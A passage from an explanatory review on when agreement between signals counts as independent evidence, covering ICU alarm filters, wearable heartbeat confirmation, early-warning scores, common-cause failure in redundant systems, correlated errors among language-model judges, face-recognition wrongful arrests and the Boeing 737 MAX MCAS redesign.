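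The practical effect depends on what share of alarms are real. In the challenge's public data, 39% were. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 11% were, with 1,405 real alarms and 11,251 false ones. If the winners' error rates held there, the immediate version would leave about 2,640 alarms, half of them real, and suppress 112 real ones. The version that waits would leave about 3,640 alarms, 38% of them real, and suppress 14 real ones.

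### Timing each beat against the heart's own movement

Fu, Raffaele and Pillai (2026), in *Multi-Sensor Fusion for False-Alarm Reduction by Timed Electromechanical Corroboration*, apply confirmation to single heartbeats in a wearable monitor. When the heart's electrical signal fires, the muscle contracts a moment later, and a vibration or sound sensor on the chest can detect the contraction. A purely electrical disturbance has no contraction after it. Their rule has four steps:

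1. During the first 40 seconds, measure how long after each electrical beat the contraction arrives, and take the median as the wearer's own delay.
2. Record the usual strength of the contraction signal at that delay.
3. For each later electrical beat, look at the period from 40 milliseconds before the expected contraction to 40 milliseconds after it.
4. Accept the beat if the contraction signal in that period reaches a set fraction of its usual strength.

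The contraction sensor can only corroborate other signals. The delay must be specific to each person because it ranged from a few milliseconds to more than 100 across the volunteers.

Fu and colleagues used three public data sets of healthy volunteers and injected false beats only into the electrical trace. Each false beat had the shape of a real one but three quarters of its height. They set the threshold so that 95% of true beats passed, then counted how many false ones passed.

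| Volunteers | Confirming sensor | False beats passing, electrical trace alone | False beats passing, with confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at rest | Vibration | 100% | 5.6% |
| 40 at rest | Vibration | 96.8% | 12.3% |
| 12 exercising | Sound | 99.8% | 34.8% |

The benefit comes from the timing of the contraction signal, not just from having a second active signal. The researchers tested this by reading the sensor 20 seconds late, which kept the signal just as active but broke its link to the beat. In the first group, at one threshold, the correctly timed rule passed 99% of true beats and 14% of false ones. With the late reading, it passed 26% of true beats and 23% of false ones, so it barely separated the two.

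The weaker result during exercise may come from the same dependence on timing. The delay shortens as the heart speeds up, but the rule keeps the delay it learned at the start. When the researchers chose the threshold using data from half of the exercising volunteers and applied it to the other half, 51.5% of false beats passed.

The 40 volunteers at rest wore four contraction sensors each, so the researchers could compare ways of combining them. These are again the shares of false beats that passed when 95% of true beats did:

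| Rule | False beats passing |
|---|---|
| Best single sensor (vibration) | 12.3% |
| All four must confirm | 10.4% |
| Three of four must confirm | 8.1% |
| Weighted sum of the best two | 6.2% |
| Weighted sum of all four | 6.7% |

Requiring all four sensors to agree was not significantly better than using the vibration sensor alone. One reason is that each sensor sometimes misses a true beat. If four sensors missed beats independently, each would have to pass 98.7% of true beats for all four to agree on 95%, so every threshold has to be looser. The three-of-four vote tolerates one miss, so its thresholds can be stricter. The sensors also made mistakes at the same time. If their errors had been independent, the "all" rule would have let through 4.7% of false beats, less than half the actual figure. Fu and colleagues think the likely cause is a false beat that comes just before a real contraction,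 which every sensor then records.

The weighted pair clearly beat the best single sensor, but its advantage over the three-of-four vote was not statistically significant. These results give a designer who already has four sensors little reason to prefer trained weights to a vote. Weighting is more useful to someone building a device with two sensors, because the same calculation shows which two to buy.

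### What another sensor is worth

The calculation uses a quantity called the deflection, *d*, which measures how far apart true and false beats lie once the noise is taken into account. Let **μ** be the list of average differences between true and false beats, one for each sensor, and let **R** be the table of the sensors' noise variances and covariances. Then

*d*² = **μ**ᵀ**R**⁻¹**μ**.

If the noise follows a normal distribution and is the same for true and false beats, the share of false beats that pass is

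*P*(false) = Q(*d* + Q⁻¹(*P*(true))),

where *P*(true) is the share of true beats that pass and Q(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *x*. At 95% of true beats, this is Q(*d* − 1.645), so a larger *d* always means fewer false beats.

For two sensors, scaled so that each has a noise variance of 1, adding the second raises *d*² by

(*μ*₂ − *ρμ*₁)² / (1 − *ρ*²),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their noise. The term *ρμ*₁ is the part of the second sensor's response that the first already predicts. Suppose the first sensor has a *μ* of 3 and the second a *μ* of 2:

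| Noise correlation | Gain in *d*² | False beats passing |
|---|---|---|
| No second sensor | – | 8.8% |
| 0 | 4.0 | 2.5% |
| 0.67 | 0 | 8.8% |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.9% |

At a correlation of two thirds, the second sensor adds nothing to the first, although it would be useful on its own. At 0.9 it helps again, because the two sensors share so much noise that subtracting one from the other removes most of it. The best rule then gives the second sensor a negative weight, so a strong reading from it counts against a true beat. A designer who had fixed that sensor's role as a corroborator would have wrongly counted the reading in favor of one.

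In the real data, adding a plastic force sensor to the vibration sensor raised *d*² by 2.10, while a ceramic one raised it by 0.64 and a heart-sound sensor by 0.08. Across all 15 possible sets of sensors, those with higher deflection tended strongly to pass fewer false beats (rank correlation −0.96). The researchers calculated both the deflections and this correlation on the same 40 people. But when they chose the pair, weights and threshold on half of the volunteers and tested them on the other half, the pair let through 5.5% of false beats, compared with 10.5% for the vibration sensor alone, and kept 93.7% of true beats.

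The researchers also added false contractions to the sensors at exactly the expected moment. When each sensor had an independent 50% chance of receiving one, the share of false beats that passed fell from 54.5% with one sensor to 27.7% with four. When every sensor received one, about 97% passed, however many sensors had to agree.

This matters in practice because a stumble or a jolt can disturb the electrodes and the chest sensors together. The injected artifacts did that only in these extra tests, and none of the volunteers had a heart emergency. The 95% setting also discards one true beat in 20. If an alarm required five accepted beats in a row and the losses were independent, five true beats would all be accepted only 77% of the time. That rate could be lower for a failing heart, which may contract too weakly for the chest sensors to confirm its beats.

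### One extreme reading or a high total

On ordinary wards, the comparable question is whether one very abnormal vital sign should be enough to summon a clinician, or whether the total score must be high. Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022) tested both rules for NEWS2, the current version of the National Early Warning Score, in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*. They used 258,678 scores from a Birmingham hospital, taking each patient's first score of the day. In 580 cases, the patient died or went to intensive care within 24 hours.

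| Call a clinician if | Scores flagged | Events caught | Reviews per event caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total is at least 5 | 13,793 | 268 | 52 |
| Total is at least 5, or any one sign scores 3 | 21,833 | 288 | 76 |
| Total is at least 4 | 26,484 | 318 | 84 |

Letting a single extreme sign trigger a review adds 8,040 reviews and catches 20 more events, or one for every 402 extra reviews. Lowering the total score that triggers a review to 4 catches one more event for every 254 extra reviews, so a hospital with staff to spare would do better to lower the total.

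The reason is that a lone extreme sign is almost no evidence that a patient will deteriorate. Among the patients whom only the single-sign rule flagged, 0.25% died or went to intensive care within a day, compared with 0.22% of all patients, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. The ST change that acts as a trigger in the coronary-care tree is much stronger evidence. The study does not count patients who recovered because someone noticed the extreme sign and treated its cause, so it may understate the value of the trigger.

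Other evidence is mixed. *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients* (2020) included Between the Flags, an Australian system in which one sign outside its limits triggers a response, and found that NEWS best separated patients who deteriorated from those who did not. But *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* found that, in an emergency department, a single-sign system was more strongly associated with death than any NEWS2 threshold. All 1,586 patients in that study were already in the two most urgent categories, and every rule predicted poorly.

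Baeyens and colleagues began with a rule chosen by expert consensus: staff would call a clinician if a patient's total on their geriatric score reached 4 or any single sign scored 3. After testing it, they recommended a threshold of 5 for the total and dropped the single-sign trigger.

### A wrist sensor acting alone

One source may be enough to trigger an alert for cardiac arrest. The detector in *Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment* uses only a green-light pulse sensor on a wristband. It raises an alert when the strength of the pulse has fallen by 67% compared with the previous two hours and the remaining signal does not look like a pulse. In the final version, both conditions must last for 20 seconds. The detector cancels the alert if it then finds ten pulses.

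The researchers tested it on intensive care patients whose doctors had decided to withdraw life support. After they adjusted it twice on 21 patients, it detected all 23 deaths in the test group, typically two and a half minutes before the pulse disappeared completely. With so few patients, the true detection rate could be as low as 82%. It raised one false alert in 172.5 hours.

That record would justify making the sensor a trigger at such a bedside, but not at home. One false alert in 172.5 hours is about 51 a year for each wearer. Cardiac arrest outside hospital affects between 50 and 100 people in 100,000 each year, so at best about one alert in 50,000 would be real. The patients were also sedated and motionless, and everyday movement would probably raise the false-alarm rate. Besides a cancel option, the researchers suggest adding a motion sensor and more colours of light. In the three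 false alerts from all stages of the study, the red and infrared signals still showed a pulse, so those signals might have been used to veto the alerts.

The study also shows that it would be dangerous to require an electrical trace to confirm a lost pulse. In 21 of the 44 patients, the heart still had organized electrical activity when the pulse disappeared. If the trace had to show a stopped heart before a lost pulse could raise an alarm, the system would have silenced the alarm for about half of these deaths. A normal electrical trace is therefore poor evidence against a lost pulse, even though a normal pulse is good evidence against an electrical alarm for a stopped heart.

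The beat-by-beat rule that Fu and colleagues propose would have the same problem, because in such a patient it would reject every electrical beat for lack of a contraction. A monitor that treated the rejected beats as noise could stay silent, so a long run of them needs to trigger its own alarm.

### Which design the results favour

The evidence best supports using a trained model's scores within fixed rules that differ by heart rhythm. Trained models removed more false alarms than the pressure veto, but when they had to classify alarms immediately, they also silenced 5% to 8% of true ones. The veto silenced no true alarms for four of the five rhythms. A reasonable design would let a model cancel an alarm only when a clean pulse signal contradicts it, never let the electrical trace cancel an alarm for a lost pulse, and give the model extra time before it cancels an alarm for ventricular tachycardia.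 Nobody has tested that combination, and the studies behind it used different patients and different labels.

They also measured alarms when what matters is whether someone reaches the patient. Suppose staff now respond in time to a share *r*₀ of real alarms. A filter loses a share *L* of those alarms but leaves fewer false ones, so staff respond to a share *r*₁ of the real alarms that remain. The filter helps if

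(1 − *L*)*r*₁ > *r*₀.

If staff now respond in time to 90% of real alarms, a filter that loses 8% of those alarms has to raise the response rate for the rest to almost 98% to break even. A filter that loses 1% has to raise it only to 91%. If fatigue has already cut the response rate to 70%, the filter that loses 8% has to raise it to 76%, which seems much easier to achieve. Whether to require confirmation therefore depends largely on how bad alarm fatigue is, and Chromik and colleagues found no standard way to measure it.

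A two-stage trial could settle this. In the first stage, the filter would run silently while every alarm still sounded, and researchers would record which real emergencies it would have cancelled. Reviewers would judge each alarm from the full electrical recording and the patient's outcome, without the pressure trace that the filter relies on. To show with 95% confidence that the filter cancels fewer than 1% of emergencies, researchers would need about 300 emergencies with none cancelled. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* recorded 12 sustained ventricular tachycardias in a month across 77 beds. At that rate, collecting 300 cases of that rhythm alone would take about two years there, or ten weeks in ten such hospitals.

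In the second stage, intensive care units would switch in random order between ordinary alarms, a pressure veto and a limited trained model. The main outcome would be the time from the start of an emergency to treatment, including when no alarm sounded.

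## When does agreement count as a second piece of evidence?

A confirming signal adds little evidence if whatever made the first signal wrong can make it wrong too. In the heartbeat tests, requiring more chest sensors to agree did not help when one disturbance reached them all. Votes, trained weights and capped scores all depend on how often signals fail together. Reliability engineers have a standard model for such shared failures in hardware. More recent measurements of AI models suggest that agreement between them is often much weaker evidence than a second independent opinion.

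### The beta factor

A common cause is one fault or deception that makes several signals wrong together. The usual model, named after the engineer Fleming, splits each channel's failures into those that affect only that channel and those that affect every channel at once. The beta factor, *β*, is the share of the second kind. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the model is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems.

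If each of three channels misses an emergency with probability *p*, a two-of-three vote misses it with a probability of about

*βp* + 3((1 − *β*)*p*)².

With *p* at 1% and *β* at 10%, the vote misses 0.1% of emergencies because of shared failures and about 0.024% because of separate ones. The total is 0.12%, compared with 0.03% if all failures were independent. The table gives the miss rates of three voting rules for channels that each miss 1%.

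| Share of failures with a common cause | One of two | Two of three | Two of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.0004% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| 30% | 0.30% | 0.31% | 0.30% |

When *β* is 10%, the choice of voting rule hardly matters for misses. The two-of-four rule misses about 250 times as many emergencies as it would with independent channels. Adding channels cannot bring the miss rate below *βp*, so redundancy can at best cut misses to a tenth of a single channel's rate.

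Engineers rarely have the data to measure *β* directly. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that they generally know a lot about how often one component fails and very little about common causes. Engineers often score the design against a checklist instead. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) describes one for digital control systems in nuclear plants. Engineers grade the system on eight factors, add up the points and divide by 51,000 to get *β*, which ranges from 0.1% with the best grade on every factor to 30% with the worst.

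Values like these would undo much of the case for testing separate channels instead of a whole car. In Mobileye's original calculation, three subsystems that each miss a danger once in about 77,000 hours could together err less than once in a billion hours. With *β* at 10%, shared misses alone would occur once in 770,000 hours, and at 0.1%, once in 77 million hours. To keep shared misses below one in a billion hours, *β* would have to be below about 0.008%. A camera and a radar have less in common than two identical pressure gauges, so their *β* may well be lower than the checklist's, but it would have to be about one-thirteenth of the checklist's best score.

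The common cause can also be a mistaken definition. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite catalogue whose publishers computed each figure twice, using different programming languages and data structures. The two results agreed on seven published counts, but three were wrong, one by more than a factor of four. Both programs imported the same list of constants, which was based on a misreading of the source catalogue's status codes. The first correction also got two codes wrong, and the new checks did not detect it. Someone found the error by reading the source's definitions line by line.

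### Why scores cannot reveal a shared origin

When a system combines several AI outputs, they may agree only because they all came from one observation. For example, a robot's software can ask a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, four differently worded questions about the same camera image and get four matching answers. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PACT, a method for deciding how much such agreement should count when a robot works alongside people.

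Suppose a program receives two identical scores. In one case both scores come from the same image, and in the other they come from different images. The program's input is the same in both cases, so its output must be too. No formula or trained network can tell the cases apart from the scores alone. Adding ratings of confidence or image quality doesn't solve this, because those can also be identical. The system needs a record of where each score came from.

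PACT uses that record as follows:

1. For each output, list the observations it came from.
2. Put outputs that share an observation in the same group.
3. Within each group, take the lowest amount of evidence that any output gives for each possible action.
4. Add the groups' evidence together.

The minimum follows from two requirements. A single output must keep all its evidence, and another output from the same observation must never increase the evidence for any action. Adding the rest of a group to any one output therefore cannot raise the total above what that output gave alone. Since this holds for every output in the group, the minimum is the most evidence that any rule can keep under these requirements. An average would break the second requirement, because an extra prompt with a more confident answer would raise it.

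Adding evidence across groups assumes that the groups are independent, but they can share a source of error. For example, the same low sun can dazzle two cameras. Jin and colleagues state that separate groups are not certified as independent.

In the camera study, each output gives a probability *p* that the robot's task has reached the right moment to act. The output adds 2*p* units of evidence for "ready" and 2(1 − *p*) for "not ready". If the totals across outputs are *R* and *N*, the combined probability of "ready" is (1 + *R*) / (2 + *R* + *N*).

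Suppose four prompts about one image give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 for "ready". Their evidence for "ready" is 1.8, 1.6, 1.8 and 1.4, and their evidence for "not ready" is 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6. PACT keeps the lowest value from each list, 1.4 and 0.2. A second camera gives a probability of 0.8, which adds 1.6 and 0.4. The totals are then 3.0 and 0.6, and the combined probability is 71%. The last column below shows the result if the second camera gives 0.1 instead.

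| Counting rule | Total evidence | "Ready" if the second camera gives 0.8 | "Ready" if it gives 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | 3.6 | 71% | 46% |
| Every output separately | 10 | 77% | 65% |
| Every output separately, with eight copies of each answer about the first image | 66 | 81% | 79% |

If each answer counts separately, the answers to four prompts about one image outweigh a contradictory reading from a second camera. Copying those answers leaves the second camera with almost no effect on the result. PACT gives the same result with or without the copies.

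### What PACT's tests found

Jin and colleagues tested PACT on recordings of robot tasks, with five cameras and four prompts per camera. When they made up to eight copies of every output, all 720 responses stayed the same for each of two models. This was guaranteed, because PACT's rule takes a minimum, which copies cannot change. The test confirms that the software follows the rule but doesn't show whether the rule is a good one.

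A better test is whether grouping changes what the robot does. The researchers also required the robot to have the right target and the estimated readiness to be rising. With the larger model, PACT then allowed 47 of 60 correct actions, and separate counting allowed 48. With the smaller model, PACT allowed 43 and separate counting allowed 42. Neither rule allowed a wrong action in 720 queries, so those two conditions were enough to prevent errors here with either way of counting evidence.

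Other results were mixed or unfavourable. Before those conditions applied, grouping by camera raised the larger model's accuracy by 3.2 percentage points and lowered the smaller model's by 3.1. On a data set of handwritten digits, counting copies as separate evidence improved two standard measures of probability forecasts in 4 of 12 tests, but errors became more common among the predictions the system ranked safest to accept. A developer who checked only those two measures would have wrongly concluded that the copies were new evidence.

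The researchers also simulated a robot handing objects to a person, and added a rule that confident, unanimous support must come from three separate groups. They built 2,400 cases in which all three of the robot's sources confidently supported the same wrong action. The rule stopped all of these actions, which the system accepted without it. In the other 28,800 cases, the rule did not change the error rate among accepted actions.

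Two of the three sources in the simulation shared an origin, which left only two groups. No case could satisfy the rule, so every confident unanimous verdict it applied to was sent for confirmation. This result is weak evidence of how useful corroboration would be in a system where genuine support could come from three groups.

In those 28,800 cases, grouping itself still cut the average error rate among accepted actions from 12.5% to 6.9% when cases were ranked by their total evidence. But PACT came last of six methods under each of the four other rankings the researchers tried before the final checks.

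The type of mistake in the record of origins also matters. When half the groupings were wrong, wrong actions occurred in 4.9% of cases if related outputs were treated as separate, and in 1.1% if unrelated outputs were merged. Ignoring origins altogether led to wrong actions in 8.8% of cases. This favours treating sources as one when it is unclear whether they are related, at least where a wrong action does more harm than a delay.

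It is easy to record that two signals came from the same camera image, but harder to record that two models share training. Jin and colleagues tested eight vision-language models, two from each of four families, to see whether models in the same family tended to err together. Of the 105 ways to divide the models into pairs, pairing by family ranked only seventh at matching the observed errors. Model family is therefore a poor substitute for measuring which models share mistakes.

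### How often language models make the same mistake

Developers often use one language model to check another, and may choose a checker from a different company in the hope that it will make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that determines how well this works. If two models err with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, both err with probability

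*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports how often GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, models from three different companies, err together. Each model judged which of two answers was better in 400 comparisons and was right 91% to 93% of the time. When one model erred, another also erred 64% of the time, 7.7 times its usual error rate. A second judge would therefore expose only about 36% of the first judge's errors, compared with about 92% if the two erred independently.

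The average correlation was 0.56. Suppose two judges each err 8% of the time when choosing between two answers that are equally likely to be better. One verdict multiplies the odds in favour of its choice by 0.92/0.08, or 11.5. If the errors were independent, a second agreeing verdict would multiply them by 11.5 again. With a correlation of 0.56, both judges are right in 88.8% of cases and both wrong in 4.8%, so together they multiply the odds by only 18.6. The second verdict therefore contributes a factor of 1.6, which is much closer to the factor of 1 for no new evidence than to the 11.5 for an independent verdict.

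A common summary is the effective number of independent votes, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges. Hossain and colleagues calculated it for several panels on the same 400 comparisons:

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
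| Five smaller open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| Six leading models and five smaller ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The ten-judge panel had more than twice as many effective votes as the first panel, but it was much less accurate, partly because tied votes counted as wrong. More independence does not make up for weak judges. The three strong models might be better for getting the best answer, while a less similar checker might be more useful for detecting when a strong model is wrong.

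Hard questions explain part of the correlation, because any model is more likely to fail on them. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each question was for the leading models, the average correlation between pairs of those models fell from about 0.47 to 0.28.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar lack of independence among nine models from seven families. On 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models agreed on 319 questions and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, but some questions divided those people too, so a model that disagreed with the majority was not always clearly wrong.

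Models often choose the same wrong answer, too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even after accounting for their developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that both erred picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of those legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Much of this agreement could come from unusually tempting wrong options, which are a common cause of error that voting doesn't protect against.

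People also share errors, though perhaps less often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The human figure comes from earlier research on other questions, so the gap is approximate.

### Does mixing models help?

Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open models. They trained probes to detect, from each model's internal activations, whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the formula, a less correlated partner can still be worse if it errs more often.

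Selecting models by their measured behaviour looks more promising. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared panels of models chosen for diversity with equally capable panels. The diverse panels gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions, on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard multi-subject test. However, the diverse panels also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered on that test. In software, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would if the models failed independently. The choice of models mattered far more than the prompts or programming languages.

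Even a full set of pairwise correlations can understate the risk that all the models in a larger panel err together. If three models each err half the time and every pair errs independently, all three could err together in anywhere from 0% to 25% of cases. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and measures the effect with 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. That result rests on 17 problems, and a wrong answer key or a grader that rejected correct answers could produce the same result. Still, Chen's proof means that a designer who relies on unanimity should measure unanimous errors directly.

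Adding copies of one model provides even less evidence. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the beta factor to three copies of an AI agent that vote on an answer. If the strongest agent's failures are all shared, the vote cannot be more reliable than that agent alone. The program that combines the answers also adds its own failures, which extra agents cannot prevent.

### When a person confirms a face match

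A person can be the second signal, but a person can also make the same error as the software. In face recognition, for example, police submit a picture, perhaps from a shop's camera, and the software searches a database for the faces that most resemble it. If the culprit is not in the database, the top result may be an innocent person who looks very similar.

Some police rules therefore make a face recognition match an escalate-only signal. According to a lawsuit, police policy in Florence, Kentucky, treats a match as a lead that cannot establish a suspect's identity. The plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, alleges that a detective relied on a match alone to arrest him for check fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026, a federal judge let the case proceed and ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an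 uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026, citing Reuters).

Other cases suggest that police do not always use a match only in its permitted role. McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, describes a woman who spent six months in jail and alleges that North Dakota police had no corroborating evidence. McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026) says that Florida officers treated possible matches as sufficient grounds for arrest. ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) reports that a Florida man is suing several police agencies over his arrest. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

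Requiring corroboration of a face recognition match does not help if the corroboration comes from the match itself. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after software matched his driving licence photograph to a store's video. Before the arrest, police showed a set of photographs to a security contractor, who picked him out but had only seen the video and had not witnessed the theft. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after the victim picked her photograph from a line-up that police had assembled following a face recognition match.

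A line-up is not fully independent of a facial recognition match, even though the eyewitness has seen the culprit. The software has already searched a large database for someone who resembles the culprit, and that resemblance can mislead the witness too. Suppose witnesses pick the culprit from a line-up 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If witnesses pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

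Under Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams, police may not arrest someone based only on a face recognition match, or on a match followed by a line-up. Before putting a matched person in a line-up, they must have independent, reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The settlement also requires a review of cases back to 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. Evidence that a suspect was at the scene would count as independent. In the Kentucky case, looking for such evidence might have prevented Osorio's arrest, since he had not been at the bank.

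Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act takes a different approach for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. It forbids acting on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities where they consider the requirement disproportionate. The requirement was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to December 2027 at the latest.

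Two people who compare the same two photographs can catch each other's lapses, but a close resemblance may fool both. If each wrongly confirms 20% of lookalikes, both would wrongly confirm 4% if their errors were independent, and 12% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Under PACT, both verdicts belong to one group. The Detroit rule protects better against lookalikes because it requires a different kind of evidence, but two reviewers may be more practical where no other evidence exists, such as at the entrance to a building.

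### What each position has to concede

Supporters of fixed roles must concede that calculating a vote's error rate requires an estimate of *β* as well as the error rates of its channels, and that estimate is often a matter of judgement. Channels with separate wiring, programming languages or vendors can still fail together, and the satellite catalogue's publishers missed a common cause of failure in their own design.

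Learned fusion can discount agreement between sources that were wrong together in the training data. But it cannot discount agreement produced by a common cause that never occurred in that data, and it cannot recognise copies unless someone records their origin. Better weights also cannot replace missing information. Kohli tried established weighting methods on the panel of nine judges. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

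Designs that set fixed limits on learned scores have to apply those limits to groups of related sources. If each source is capped at 4 points and the threshold for action is 5, two sources with a common cause can together score 8 points and trigger an action. A shared cap would prevent that, but making the groups too broad can lower accuracy. When Jin and colleagues merged all five cameras into one group, the larger model's accuracy fell from 78% to 55%.

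### How to measure independence

The most direct way to measure whether two signals err together is to compare how often signal B errs when signal A has erred with how often B errs overall. Designers should measure this separately for false alarms and misses, since a disturbance may cause one but not the other. Comparing cases of similar difficulty would help distinguish errors caused by a specific shared weakness from errors that occur because the cases are hard.

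About 100 errors by A would be enough to estimate B's share to within ten percentage points. If A errs 8% of the time, collecting that many takes about 1,200 cases with known answers. Hossain and colleagues suggest using about 100 trusted examples to choose a voting rule, but that sample would contain only about eight errors by each strong judge.

Independence is much harder to show when failures are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that *β* is below 1% would take about 300 failures of one channel, with none shared by the others. Mobileye's target of a billion hours requires *β* to be below about 0.008%, which would take about 39,000 failures to show. At one failure per 77,000 hours, that is 3 billion hours of driving, as much as testing the whole system directly would take. Independence was supposed to make that much driving unnecessary, so ordinary test driving cannot be the way to establish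 it.

Engineers can learn faster by testing suspected common causes, for example by driving into low sun or heavy rain and counting the dangers that both channels miss. This covers only causes someone has thought of, and it doesn't show how often they occur on ordinary roads.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to detect errors shared by two language models without knowing the correct answers. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. In one of their tests, 37% of the claims both models accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 11% were. It misses a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so finding few shared errors does not prove that the models are independent.

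Researchers could film a staged theft, use face recognition to search a database that does not contain the actor, and put the closest match in a line-up. They could then compare how often witnesses pick that person with how often they pick another innocent person who fits the same verbal description but whom the software did not select.

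## Faulty and falsified sensors in aircraft and cars

Airliners carry two or three copies of their important sensors, so one broken copy need not cause an accident. Whether it does depends on how the software uses that sensor's readings when the others disagree. Two aircraft designs had flaws in this logic that were discovered only after people were hurt. Since 2022, deliberate interference with satellite navigation has exposed another weakness on thousands of flights. Cars face the same problem, and some use trained models to combine their sensor readings.

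### One sensor that could push the nose down

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. At a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, these engines make the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added MCAS, software that moves the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but a high reading from one of them could trigger MCAS without corroboration from the other.

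The US aviation regulator's review, FAA (2020), explains what happened when the sensor gave a falsely high reading in manual flight with the flaps up:

1. MCAS moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, which pushed the nose down.
2. The pilot pressed a switch on the control wheel to bring the nose back up.
3. When the pilot released the switch, MCAS reset.
4. Five seconds later, with the reading still high, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

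According to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, the pilots of Lion Air Flight 610 went through this cycle 24 times in October 2018 before they lost control. All 189 people on board died. A repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor. Less than five months later, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after a similar sequence, killing 157.

Pilots could override MCAS for five seconds with the switch on the control wheel, or disable it for good with two switches on the centre console. On the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the crash, the crew used the console switches and landed safely. The FAA at first took this as evidence that an average crew could handle the failure. After the second crash, it required that safety not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. A cockpit message that the two sensors disagreed would have helped, but it worked only on aircraft fitted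 with an optional gauge.

In the redesign, the flight computers compare the two sensors. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight. For smaller differences, the software takes the median of the two current readings and its own previous result, which starts at zero. The result can therefore rise above the MCAS threshold only if both sensors read above it, so neither sensor can trigger MCAS unless the other corroborates it. MCAS also gives only one command for each episode of high angle of attack, and a further limit ensures that the pilots can always hold the aircraft level with the control column.

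As an invented example, suppose each sensor reads falsely high on one flight in a million, and 1% of those failures affect both sensors. In 100 million flights, the original design would wrongly push the nose down about 100 times. The new design would do so about once, but it would switch MCAS off on about 200 flights. That is a good trade-off because MCAS matters only in manoeuvres that airliners rarely make.

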